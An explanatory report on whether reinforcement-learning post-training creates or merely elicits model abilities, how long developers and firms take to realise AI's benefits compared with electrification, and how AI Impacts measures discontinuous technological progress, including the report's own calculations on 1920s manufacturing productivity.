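A large gain on a test could mean that the model has learned something new, or that it now reliably does what it could already do occasionally. To tell these apart, researchers give the pretrained model many attempts at each problem and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

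1 − (1 − q)^k

A model that solves a problem only 1 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If reinforcement learning merely raises the success rate per attempt on problems like this one, the trained model should do much better than the original on the first attempt but lose its lead as the number of attempts grows.

In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared several open models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on maths, programming and questions about images. The trained versions solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the originals solved more when given enough attempts. On one set of maths problems, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version after 128 attempts. On the 30 problems of the 2024 mathematics competition, a smaller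 pretrained model solved every problem its trained version did, plus four more. Training had made the models solve some problems more often but had made them less likely to solve others at all.

With so many attempts, some correct answers could be lucky guesses, especially in a competition where every answer is a whole number below 1,000. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems and found that most of these problems had at least one sound solution. A more serious limitation is that research groups trained the models in fairly short runs, so the results may not carry over to the much longer training that large companies can afford.

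In the best experiment on the other side, Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) used skills that could not have been in the model's pretraining data. They invented functions that rearrange or alter strings of letters, gave them meaningless names and taught them one at a time to an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Then they hid the definitions and used reinforcement learning to train the model on problems that fed the output of one function into another.

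The model got better at combinations it had never practised. Accuracy rose from close to zero to about 30 percent on problems with three nested functions, and to about 15 percent on problems with four. Practice on single functions did not have this effect, and neither did training the model to imitate its own correct solutions to the two-function problems. The failure of imitation is hard to explain if the model already had the ability and training only had to elicit it. A sceptic could reply that Llama had seen many nested functions in computer code. Even so, the experiment shows that reinforcement learning can turn separate skills into a method that works on harder problems than those in training.

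The two results are compatible. Yue and colleagues tested problems that the pretrained models could often solve given enough attempts, which left little room to observe new abilities. Yuan and colleagues built a task that the starting model almost always failed. They also had to teach it the individual functions first, which makes sense because the method can only reinforce successes that occur.

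*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) examines what post-training improves. It uses Olmo 3, an open family whose developer publishes the model after instruction tuning, after training on preferences and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Each version wrote out its reasoning for addition problems, and the researchers then asked the other versions to give the final answer using that reasoning. All three did about equally well when given the same reasoning, and all three did better with reasoning from the final version than from the earlier ones.

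So the last stage of training improved the reasoning the model wrote down, while earlier versions could already use good reasoning when given it. This somewhat favours elicitation, but only for addition, and the experiment did not test whether the earlier versions could have written equally good reasoning given enough attempts. All three stages also included a lot of maths, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning added by itself.

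The distinction matters most to users when answers are hard to check. A programmer with a complete set of tests can run a pretrained model 256 times, at 256 times the cost, and keep the version that passes. A patient asking about a drug has no such test, so one correct answer in 256 attempts is of no use because the patient can't tell which it is.

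## Does post-training resemble the complementary inventions of the past?

Post-training can make a model far more useful without changing the pretraining, much as unit drive got more out of electric motors that already worked well. But factory owners had to rebuild their factories to benefit, whereas ChatGPT users get an improved model by opening the same web page as before. Much of electrification's delay came from what users had to buy, build and learn. If post-training spares them most of that, past delays are a poor guide to how long its benefits will take to arrive.

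### "Unhobbling" and the case for the analogy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, gave an early statement of the idea in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), where he called it "unhobbling". He argued that pretrained models have great latent ability but that obvious handicaps limit its use. He gave step-by-step prompting as one remedy, noting that most people would also do badly on a maths problem if they had to answer with the first thing that came to mind. He counted such improvements separately from algorithms that make pretraining more efficient, which is close to the distinction between a complement and a better core technology.

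His best evidence comes from METR, which tested GPT-4 on a set of tasks for AI agents. The pretrained model alone completed 5 percent of them. GPT-4 completed 20 percent with the post-training it had at release in 2023. By mid-2024, better post-training, tools and harnesses had raised that to nearly 40 percent, about eight times the pretrained model's rate, with the same core technology.

He expected more from letting models think for longer. At about 100 tokens a minute, a human pace, GPT-4 could do a few minutes' worth of coherent thinking, and millions of tokens would be worth months. In the board game Hex, a 2021 experiment found that about 16 times more computation during play could replace a tenfold increase in training. If language models behaved similarly, 10,000 times more thinking would be worth at least a thousandfold increase in pretraining. A board game is thin support for a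 number that large. But he also guessed that a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach models to plan and correct their own errors, and OpenAI released o1 three months later. (Having worked there, he may have had more than trends to go on.)

So the analogy has a good basis. Developers had already paid for an expensive core technology, a cheaper invention made it usable, and its value rose even though the core had not improved. This pattern fits optical fibre better than the motor. In a factory, the complement was often a whole new building, which cost far more than the motors inside it. Fibre was expensive to lay but comparatively cheap to upgrade, and the carriers that owned it could upgrade it without requiring their customers to change anything.

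### Is post-training part of the core technology?

The main objection to the comparison is that the company that pretrains a model usually post-trains it too, and sells the result as one product. Few customers use the pretrained model. On this view, GPT-3 was an unfinished product that OpenAI later finished, which doesn't count as a late payoff. Developers also have to run post-training again for each new pretrained model, even if they reuse the data and methods, whereas a factory could keep a good layout when it replaced its motors.

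DSL was a complement to copper wire even though telephone companies owned both the wire and the DSL equipment in their exchanges, so common ownership doesn't settle whether post-training is a complement. It does change the incentive to invest. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argued that when separate firms make the core technology and its complements, each tends to invest too little and too late, because much of the benefit goes to the other. A company that makes both keeps more of the benefit. It also knows what the next core technology will look like and when it will arrive, which the lathe makers of 1900 did not.

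Post-training therefore works like a complement but avoids one of the usual causes of delay. Firms that buy AI do something closer to factory redesign when they change who does what, which steps they keep and how they check the results. We can call post-training, harnesses and products developer-side complements, and customers' changes to their own work user-side complements.

| | Factory redesign around unit drive | Post-training | Firms' reorganisation around AI |
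|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | Factory owners, relying on toolmakers and utilities | Mostly the developer of the pretrained model | The firms that use AI |
| Cost | More motor capacity, new machines and often a new building | Once a small fraction of the cost of pretraining, now much more | Mostly staff time and software, which nobody measures well |
| What it displaces | Shafts, belts and serviceable buildings | The previous version of the model, and some users' habits | Procedures, older software, skills and some jobs |
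| How it spreads | Plant by plant, over decades | To a product's users in one update | Firm by firm, at a speed still unknown |
| Was the benefit foreseeable? | To some engineers by about 1900 | The need was, the timing was not | In outline only |

Users' attachment to existing models is a limited form of old capital in post-training. When OpenAI replaced an earlier model with GPT-5 in 2025, many users complained that they had lost a personality they liked. Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan described this to the technology publisher O'Reilly as a new kind of switching cost. Still, a company can reverse an update in a day, and OpenAI soon brought the old model back for subscribers.

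New methods also spread quickly between developers. DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with openly available parameters, about four months after o1. By contrast, a carrier or mill copying a rival's equipment had to order it, install it and usually wait for suppliers.

It is harder to compare how foreseeable the complements were. Some people saw the advantage of electricity in factories early, and Crocker was reporting large gains in output by 1901. In the popular account, which BBC World Service's *Dynamo* repeats, factory owners missed it because their steam systems worked well. Engineers also disagreed for decades about which machines should have their own motors. In AI, the researchers who published a set of competition maths problems in 2021 wrote that larger models alone would probably not solve it and that the field would need new algorithms. They were broadly right about the complement,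 but the best score rose from about 5 percent to 50 percent by mid-2022, which Aschenbrenner notes was far above the top of the range that professional forecasters had given.

How people will use a technology seems even harder to predict. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described how AI might develop up to 2026. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say his predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo conceded.

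### Dating the developers' lags

OpenAI's releases allow a rough measurement of how long developer-side complements take. The answer depends on which pretrained model starts the clock.

| Core technology | Complement | Lag |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | InstructGPT, January 2022 | 20 months |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 30 months |
| GPT-3.5, trained by early 2022 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Under 12 months |
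| GPT-4, March 2023 | o1, September 2024 | 18 months |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | o1, September 2024 | 4 months |

The two and a half years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT overstate the delay. OpenAI built ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, a newer series of models, so part of that time went into improving the core technology. InstructGPT is the cleaner comparison because it was GPT-3 with further training. Similarly, o1 was probably built on GPT-4o, not the original GPT-4. The shortest lags in the table understate the delay because they start from a model that arrived when the complement was nearly ready. Overall, these complements took roughly one and a half to two and a half years from the first model that could have used them.

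Those figures could understate the delay slightly, because a model exists before its release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, 25 months before it released o1.

The complementary inventions often existed years before they were widely used. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for reinforcement learning on human preferences in 2017, three years before GPT-3, and used it to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. The time after 2020 went into making the method work well on a large language model and building a product around it. Norin 10 wheat had similarly existed for decades before its descendants reached farms in Mexico and India.

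Both of these cases are famous successes, so they have the same flaw as the historical ones. A pretrained model might still allow some large improvement that nobody has found, and its lag would not appear in any table yet.

A release date also doesn't show when people began to benefit. ChatGPT had about 100 million users within two months. Reasoning models spread much more slowly, even though anyone with a ChatGPT subscription could choose one from a menu. Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after the models' release, fewer than 1 percent of free users chose one on a given day. Among paying users, the figure was under 7 percent, according to Narayanan's interview with O'Reilly.

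OpenAI changed this in August 2025 with GPT-5, which automatically spent longer reasoning when a question seemed to need it. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the share of people using reasoning models each day had risen from under 1 percent to 7 percent among free users and from 7 to 24 percent among subscribers. If the lag from GPT-4 is measured to GPT-5's release, it was about 29 months instead of 18. The extra 11 months came from slow adoption by users, but OpenAI ended that delay by changing the product.

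### Why users may take much longer

Most user-side complements are harder to supply than a menu setting. Narayanan and Kapoor have made the best-known argument that these complements will take decades, beginning with their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to have profound effects, as electricity did, but expect those effects to arrive more slowly than new capabilities. Newman's *Lab vs. Life* sets out the steps they have in mind: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms start to use the products, and then organisations, laws and norms adapt. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan compares the last step to the electrification of factories.

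Their slogan is that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can deploy a new ability to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. In August 2024, about 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The study behind those figures estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percent, which implies that an hour of work with AI produced about a quarter more than an hour without it. A larger gain per hour would have added little to the total because people used AI for so few hours.

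Safety concerns slow the later steps further. Epic, a health software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. A hospital that remembers this will want to test the next tool on its own patients, which takes time however good the tool is. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024.

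They also think slow use can hold back the technology itself. A program can learn chess by playing against itself for a few hours, but self-driving cars took about two decades, partly because developers had to put cars on real roads to find out what went wrong. Where this is true, developer-side complements also have to wait for users. This applies less to programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and post-training has moved fastest.

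These figures on use are from 2023 to 2025, before agents worked very well. The argument is that effects will be slow even if capabilities advance quickly, so better models would not count against it. Evidence of firms changing how they work would, but so far there isn't much. Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, reported in November that businesses were spending billions of dollars on AI tools for their staff but that most had not worked out what to do next. McKinsey's *Growth favors the bold* cites a survey in which nearly 90 percent of companies regularly used AI somewhere in the business, while 37 percent credited it with any effect on operating profit.

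Surveys that cover more small firms find lower AI use. In the United States, 40 percent of information technology firms and 24 percent of property firms reported using AI in May 2026, according to Export Finance Australia's *World—Artificial intelligence provides upside for growth and productivity*. None of these surveys can show whether the eventual lag will be five years or forty, because ChatGPT is four years old.

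#### The economists' argument for long lags

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, reach a similar conclusion even though they believe that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way. They consider growth of more than 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in rich countries over the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. They expect AI to affect growth with "long and variable lags", a phrase Milton Friedman used about monetary policy.

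They recommend starting from how rich people might be in 15 years and working back to the growth rate. Being twice as rich by then requires growth of 4.7 percent a year, and being ten times as rich requires 16.6 percent. At 16.6 percent, people would be a hundred times as rich after 30 years.

In their view, growth would reach double digits only if five things happened. Automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy. People would have to keep spending heavily on what AI automates, rather than shift their money to things it can't, such as personal care or land. Firms would have to invest and find buyers for the extra output. AI-driven cyberattacks would have to do little damage. Finally, AI would have to automate research so thoroughly that technology improved explosively.

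Only the first of these is mainly about adoption, and the second limits the gain even after adoption is complete. Suppose half of all work goes into things that AI can make with a tenth of the labour, the other half still takes as much labour as before, and people want the two kinds of output in fixed proportions. Once the displaced workers have all moved to other work, the economy can produce 100 ÷ 55, or about 1.8 times, as much as before. If the automated half needed no labour at all, output would only double.

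In the same example, growth is about 4 percent a year if the change takes 15 years and about 16 percent if it takes four. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's research institute, finds a similarly wide range with a much fuller model. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then and growth reaches 15 percent a year. People who agree about what the models can do may therefore disagree widely about growth because they disagree about how long firms will take to change. Moll has bet that American growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033.

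### Could agents do the reorganising?

Newman thinks people who expect fast change have two good replies to Narayanan and Kapoor. AI might adapt itself to a job, whereas people had to adapt jobs to earlier technologies. And if most firms are slow, a few quick ones may take their customers.

Aschenbrenner made a strong version of the first reply in 2024. He expected the AI of the next few years to need a great deal of tedious work before firms could use it well. A later agent might need almost none, because it could join a company like a remote employee, read the internal documents, attend calls and use the same software as everyone else. If such an agent arrived while firms were still fitting the older tools into their work, its economic value could come rather suddenly, which he compared to a sonic boom. Developer-side complements would then have become good enough to replace many user-side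 ones.

An AI agent that takes over one person's work while the rest of the firm stays the same resembles an electric motor connected to a factory's old line shafts. Those motors usually saved little, so the history of factories alone suggests that such an agent would too. But power was at most about 3 percent of a factory's costs, so even free power would not have transformed its finances. Workers receive about 60 percent of American national income, so a cheap substitute for some of their labour could be very valuable even in a badly organised firm. This is probably the best reason to doubt that AI has to take as long to pay off as the electric motor did.

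An AI agent would still have to be a real substitute for a new employee, who can sign a contract, take the blame for a mistake and learn from colleagues what nobody has written down. However good the model is, firms will have to decide which of their systems an agent may use and who is responsible for what it does. Developers can help by sending engineers to work inside customers' businesses, as OpenAI does, including with the tractor maker John Deere and its farmers. Detroit Edison similarly lent out motors and did the engineering for free. Such help shortens the wait for the customers who get it, but it is expensive and can reach only a few at a time.

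Electrification provides mixed support for the reply about competition. Damron found that many old cotton mills in North Carolina went without electricity for years despite large gains from adopting it, yet new mills did not quickly drive them out. A start-up selling software or legal advice needs less capital than a cotton mill and can grow faster, so it may put more pressure on older rivals than the new mills did. Competitive pressure will be much weaker in hospitals, schools and government offices.

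*AI is Not Normal Technology* questions the logic of the slow view. Even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, as most technologies' effects do, they won't necessarily stay gradual. This is correct, so we can't tell from the weak figures of 2026 whether the effects will accelerate, but the argument gives no reason to expect that they will.

In an earlier essay, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas argued that bottlenecks would delay the gains but that retraining, reorganisation and better tools would reveal them sooner rather than later. In November 2026, introducing a paper with Andrew Koh and Shane Legg, he wrote that agents had improved exponentially while the economy seemed almost unchanged. He suggested that the missing ability was coordination. Firms produce most things through many people working together, so an agent that is excellent alone may change little until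 agents can also divide up work and cooperate. Developers could train agents to do this. If Imas is right, the missing complement would come partly from developers and could arrive on their timetable.

### What still follows from electrification

The electric motor's forty-year lag does not carry over to post-training. Developers can improve an existing model without waiting for old buildings to wear out or power stations to be built, and they have a strong incentive to do it themselves. Their own record of roughly two years is short and drawn from successes, but it is a better guide than the motor's history.

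The forty-year delay is also an unreliable guide for firms that use AI, though the reasons for the delay are a reliable one. We probably learn as little from counting the firms that have bought AI as from counting electric motors when many of them still turned line shafts. A better indicator would be whether new firms, which have no old procedures to protect, organise themselves differently and outperform established ones. In North Carolina, that comparison gave an early sign of where the industry was heading.

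The lesson about gradual change also applies only to how firms adopt AI. Firms will probably reorganise around AI in different years, as factories did around unit drive, which would spread out the effect on national productivity. But a developer's update reaches every user at once, so changes in what people can do with a model are not spread out in the same way. Because the economic effects come later, a large change in what people can do could stay hidden for some time.

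## How do historical records decide what counts as a jump?

Whether an advance in technology counts as a jump depends on the trend before it. A ship twice the size of its predecessors is remarkable if ships had been growing by one percent a year, but less so if they had been doubling in size every decade. The main dataset on such jumps, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), measures each one by how many more years the old trend would have taken to reach the same level. AI Impacts began the investigation to learn how likely sudden progress in AI is, and last updated it substantially in April 2020.

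### From ninety suggestions to 38 trends

AI Impacts staff collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. According to the group's *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, these came from questions posted on Facebook and Quora, a bounty on its website, personal contacts and image searches for abrupt-looking graphs. By December 2019, about fifty suggestions were still unexamined or only partly examined. The staff also added examples along the way and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas.

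A suggestion such as "the cotton gin" has to be turned into a specific trend before anyone can look for a jump. Progress in removing seeds from cotton could be measured by the weight a worker cleans in a day, the cost of cleaning it or the number of injuries, among other things. The staff favoured measures that seemed likely to contain a jump and had clear data that was easy to find. They left out many suggestions because they found no data. They also avoided measures that nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, because jumps in them are easy to find and mean little.

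Requiring clear data favours things that people have long recorded, such as heights, lengths and speeds. Of the 38 trends, 24 track what AI Impacts calls features, which are good to have but not the main point of the product or research. Only three track net value with costs included. Because the staff went looking for jumps, they describe their results as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump.

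### Measuring a jump in years

Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, a new invention takes it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, and five years have passed, so AI Impacts calls this a 95-year discontinuity. In general,

discontinuity = (new level − last level) / past rate − years passed

For an exponential trend, the same formula works with the logarithms of the levels. The choice of curve can change the answer substantially. If the record in this example had started at 500 units and taken fifty years to reach 600, a straight line would give the 95 years above, but an exponential curve would give about 74. The staff assumed one of these two shapes unless the data clearly followed another, and leaned towards an exponential curve when unsure.

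*Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives the example of suspension bridges. Between 1826 and 1929, the longest span grew from 176 to 564 metres, or 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres, an increase that would have taken about 130 years at the earlier rate.

A data point counts as a discontinuity if it is at least ten years ahead of the trend, and as a large one if it is at least a hundred years ahead. A researcher also judged whether each discontinuity was "robust", meaning a clear break with a well-established trend. A point far above a few scattered, unreliable figures may not be a real jump, because the trend itself is uncertain. For instance, two early cotton gins seem to have been more than a thousand years ahead, but the records from the 1700s are so poor that they may omit the steps in between.

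The formula divides by the past rate, so a slow trend is much easier to get ahead of than a fast one. Before the pyramids, the tallest structures took about seven thousand years to go from 5 to 13 metres, so one extra metre equalled more than 500 years of progress. In a field that doubles its performance every year, an invention would need a thousandfold improvement to get ten years ahead. The number of years therefore measures how surprising an advance was given the trend, but it is a poor measure of how much the advance mattered.

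The size of a jump depends on the curve used to project the earlier trend. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbola, a curve that steepens until it reaches infinity at a finite date. The hyperbola fits the earlier data well, though a shipbuilder of the time might not have thought to use one. Korzekwa says the staff disagreed over whether they were describing how progress happened or simulating a forecast someone could have made at the time.

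### Catching up and speeding up

Subtracting the years that passed excludes advances that only catch up with the old trend. Suppose the record in the first example had stayed at 600 for a hundred years before reaching 800. The result would be 200 / 2 − 100, or zero. Users would have gained a third more performance at once after a century without improvement, but the new record would be exactly on the old trend.

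The other rule covers trends that speed up permanently. AI Impacts kept the old trend after one surprisingly high point, but after two in a row it generally accepted that growth had become faster and compared the third point with the new trend.

Suppose a measure rises by one unit a year for fifty years and by ten units a year from then on, with a data point every two years. The first fast point adds 20 units in two years, which puts it 18 years ahead of the past trend. The second is about 13 years ahead, because the average past rate has gone up a little. The third and all later points are compared with the new rate and score zero, so a permanent tenfold acceleration counts as only two discontinuities.

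With a data point every year, the first two fast points would be only 9 and 7.5 years ahead, and there would be no discontinuity at all. If growth becomes k times as fast and the next data point comes d years later, that point is ahead by

(k − 1) × d years

A step of 200 units on a trend of two units a year equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, however often someone takes measurements. The method is therefore well suited to finding steps, but whether it registers a change in slope depends partly on how far apart the measurements are. For example, around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, the land speed record went from rising by 1.8 miles per hour a year to rising by 164. But new records came so close together that none was ten years ahead of a straight line through all the earlier ones.

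### What AI Impacts found

| Type of discontinuity | Number found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---:|---:|
| All (at least 10 years) | 88 | 20 (53%) |
| Large (at least 100 years) | 39 | 15 (39%) |
| Robust | 20 | 16 (42%) |
| Large and robust | 14 | 12 (32%) |

These 88 discontinuities came from 63 events, since one event can affect several related trends. Only ten events produced large, robust discontinuities. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists these events as the Pyramid of Djoser, the Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first intercontinental missile and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

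On average, a trend had about one large, robust discontinuity per thousand years, and these discontinuities accounted for 14 percent of its total progress. Most trends had none, but among those with at least one, discontinuities accounted for 38 percent of progress. A forecaster who always expected the old trend to continue would have been right about jumps in nearly every year but would have missed a substantial part of the progress in some fields.

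The yearly rate is hard to apply to a modern technology. The staff chose trends that seemed likely to jump, which makes the rate too high. But some of their data go back thousands of years, to times when little was changing and hardly anyone kept records, which lowers the rate. Most of the discontinuities they found happened after 1800. The 32 percent is also hard to apply, because it is the chance of a jump at any point in the period studied, which might be ten years or several thousand.

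Grace also noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had sharp changes in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She had not measured this carefully, but thought that if the relationship was real, a jump would be a sign of more fast progress to come. Some of the overlap follows from the method, since the first point after a large acceleration counts as a discontinuity whenever the gap in the data is long enough. A jump may still be a useful sign, but many of the jumps in the dataset may therefore be the beginnings of slope changes, which are not evidence that progress usually comes in steps.

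People still use the study as a base rate in debates about AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites it to argue that large jumps are rare in fields where people are working hard to improve performance. The study gives only limited support for the qualification about effort, because Grace listed the effect of greater effort as an open question.

The DeepMind paper's second argument is about complements. If a technology needs several parts to work together, a breakthrough in one leaves the others as bottlenecks, so overall progress stays fairly smooth. This is a good reason to expect most breakthroughs to have limited effects. But the last part to arrive can have a large effect because the others are already in place, as with the optical amplifier, which let carriers send sixteen times as much data through fibre they had already laid.

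### Sempere's survey of ordinary technologies

To estimate how common jumps are, one needs a list of technologies not chosen for their jumps. In 2020 the forecaster Nuño Sempere took 50 from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, including aviation, printing, condoms and roller coasters. He read about each, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether its progress had been discontinuous. He thought 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the discontinuities "big", which is 24 percent of the 50 technologies.

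He then assumed that about a third of those 12 would be large and robust by AI Impacts' standards, which gives 4 in 50, or 8 percent. To estimate a yearly rate, he left out printing, whose big discontinuity came in 1450, four centuries before the next one on his list. For the other 11 technologies, the first big discontinuity came an average of 88 years after the technology began, counting from 1750 for any that were older. That implies roughly a 1 percent chance per year for a technology that has a jump at some point. Multiplying this by a chance of about 10 percent that a technology ever has one gives about 0.1 percent a year for technologies in general.

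AI Impacts' rate of one per thousand years is also 0.1 percent a year, but this only weakly confirms Sempere's estimate. He assumed that a third would qualify, which matches the 32 percent in AI Impacts' own results, so the two estimates are not fully independent. For AI, he raised the chance of a large, robust discontinuity to about 30 percent, with perhaps a 2 percent chance each year if one is going to happen. He said he had no principled way of choosing these numbers.

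Relying on judgement let him include changes for which nobody has a good data series. He counted printing as a big discontinuity, whereas AI Impacts could not confirm a robust one because its figures for early book prices were too uncertain. But he also mixed different kinds of change. He included aluminium because its cost fell, cars because of Ford's speed of production, and petroleum because the industry took off around 1850. The use of something can grow rapidly without any sudden improvement in it.

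A researcher at AI Impacts replied that the two studies covered different stages of selection. The 32 percent figure was the share of promising candidates that turned out to have a large, robust jump, while Sempere had estimated the share of ordinary technologies that would become promising candidates. The researcher found Sempere's 8 percent reasonable but possibly too high, because some Wikipedia entries cover very broad fields. Robotics, for example, includes many separate technologies, so at least one of them has probably had a jump even if jumps are rare.

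AI Impacts had also examined eight of the 50 technologies and found large, robust discontinuities in three. Sempere had judged a big discontinuity plausible in seven of the eight, so about 43 percent of those seven passed the stricter test, somewhat more than the third he had assumed. He said eight cases were too few to settle anything. He also divided his list into broad and narrow fields and found big discontinuities in 24 percent of each, which counts against the worry about breadth, although he sorted the fields partly by intuition.

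The researcher thought it might be right to treat AI as one of the broad fields. In that case, a jump somewhere in AI is fairly likely but may not matter much. Sudden improvements in diagnosing cancer and in predicting geopolitics would both count as jumps, though the cancer one would be less worrying.

### Newer datasets

Two datasets from 2026 are far larger, but neither measures jumps in years ahead of a trend, so they cannot update AI Impacts' rates.

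In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used about 1.74 million records of electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. For each capability, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they tracked the level reached by only the best one percent of each year's products. They counted an advance whenever that level rose by more than about 26 percent between one year with enough data and the next. In 29 hand-picked capabilities, 49 of 63 spells of fast improvement (78 percent) lasted a single year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year accounted for 79 percent of the improvement on average.

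Chance alone could produce something similar to the steps these figures seem to show. In a wider set of 204 capabilities, advances occurred in about 11 percent of the years studied. If they came at random at that rate, about 89 percent of fast spells would last only one year, which is more than M'Hamdi and Jeong found. The 79 percent is also high partly because they picked periods that started with a big gain. Their forecasts are more informative. They tried to predict advances from a capability's own history, then added twenty facts about the products and manufacturers in the market, which made the forecasts worse in 15 of 19 test years.

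Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, examined 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks in nine areas, including superconductors, protein structures, Formula 1 and AI benchmarks. In all nine, new records came in clusters with long gaps between them. The longer a task had gone without a new record, the longer the wait for the next one tended to be. This supports Grace's suspicion that more progress tends to follow fast progress. But a record in this dataset can be a tiny improvement, and Yin and Wang measure waiting times in attempts instead of years, so forecasters can't use the result to predict how large the next records will be or how many months they will take.

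## Do those records miss late payoffs?

Late payoffs should be easiest to see in measures of net value, but only three of AI Impacts' 38 trends measured it, and none of those three had a discontinuity. Grace warns in a footnote that these trends were particularly hard to measure, so the staff were more likely to have missed jumps in them.

Even with good data, finding no discontinuity in three trends would mean little. Eighteen of the 38 trends had no discontinuity of any size, so the chance that three picked at random would all lack one is about one in ten. The chance that all three would lack a large, robust discontinuity is about three in ten.

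The data also seem to have been poor. Grace describes three attempts to compare costs with benefits, which are probably the trends in question. Nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives, but she calls the estimates very uncertain. It was unclear from the evidence whether Eli Whitney's cotton gin sharply cut the cost of cleaning a given value of cotton. The staff had no ready figures for the full burden of treating syphilis, including the misery of taking the drugs, so they formed a rough impression. Across the whole study, seven trends had so little data that the staff mostly asked only whether one particular advance could have been a jump, and they found no discontinuities in any of the seven.

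Narrower measures jumped far more often. The 16 trends that tracked product features, such as ship size or the firing rate of guns, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano thinks qualities that nobody is trying to improve can change very quickly, whereas companies already work hard on usefulness and take easy gains as they appear. That would make the difference real. Grace raises another possibility, that features are easier to measure. Christiano's explanation works less well for late payoffs, because a company can't take a gain that depends on something nobody has invented yet.

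### The 1920s by AI Impacts' method

Factory productivity is not among the 38 trends, so the calculations below are this report's own. They apply AI Impacts' formula to the productivity surge that followed electrification.

Kendrick's index of output per hour in American manufacturing, which Devine reprints, stood at 100 in 1879, 186.6 in 1919 and 321.5 in 1929. It rose by an average of 2.165 points a year up to 1919. If the trend was a straight line, the 1929 figure was ahead of it by

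(321.5 − 186.6) / 2.165 − 10 ≈ 52 years

If the trend was exponential, with growth of about 1.56 percent a year, the result is

ln(321.5 / 186.6) / 0.0156 − 10 ≈ 25 years

AI Impacts would probably have chosen the straight line. It usually treated a trend as linear if it did not curve upwards, and this index rose by 27 points in the first decade and by about 20 in each of the next three. It might also have called the jump robust because the trend was so steady. By this test, the best-known late payoff in history is a discontinuity, though not a large one.

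Total factor productivity gives a wider range. David and Wright report a 76 percent rise, following growth of less than one percent a year. That rise puts the 1929 level 47 years ahead of a trend of 1 percent a year and 103 years ahead of a trend of 0.5 percent. The 103-year lead would make it a large discontinuity. With the lower estimate of 67 percent, which fits Kendrick's table better, the leads are 42 and 93 years. Whether the surge counts as large therefore depends on small differences in the slow growth rate that preceded it.

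The result changes completely with yearly data. David and Wright's trend rates for labour productivity are 1.5 percent a year before the war and 5.1 percent in the 1920s. Growth became 3.4 times as fast, so one year at the new rate puts productivity only 2.4 years ahead of the old trend. Growth would have to become eleven times as fast for the first fast year to count as a discontinuity.

| Measure | Time between figures | Earlier trend | Years ahead |
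|---|---:|---|---:|
| Output per hour | 10 years | Straight line, 1879–1919 | 52 |
| Output per hour | 10 years | Exponential, 1879–1919 | 25 |
| Total factor productivity, up 76% | 10 years | 1% a year | 47 |
| Total factor productivity, up 76% | 10 years | 0.5% a year | 103 |
| Output per hour, growing 5.1% a year | 5 years | 1.5% a year | 12 |
| Output per hour, growing 5.1% a year | 2 years | 1.5% a year | 4.8 |
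| Output per hour, growing 5.1% a year | 1 year | 1.5% a year | 2.4 |

The same event can appear as a jump in data collected every ten years and as a change in slope in yearly data. The US government took its census of manufactures every five years until 1919 and every two years in the 1920s. If growth was steady, that change of schedule alone would have turned a jump between censuses into a series of unremarkable increases.

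The computer boom would not count even in ten-year data. American output per hour grew by about 1.5 percent a year before 1995 and about 2.65 percent a year over the next decade, so by the end of that decade it was less than eight years ahead of the old trend.

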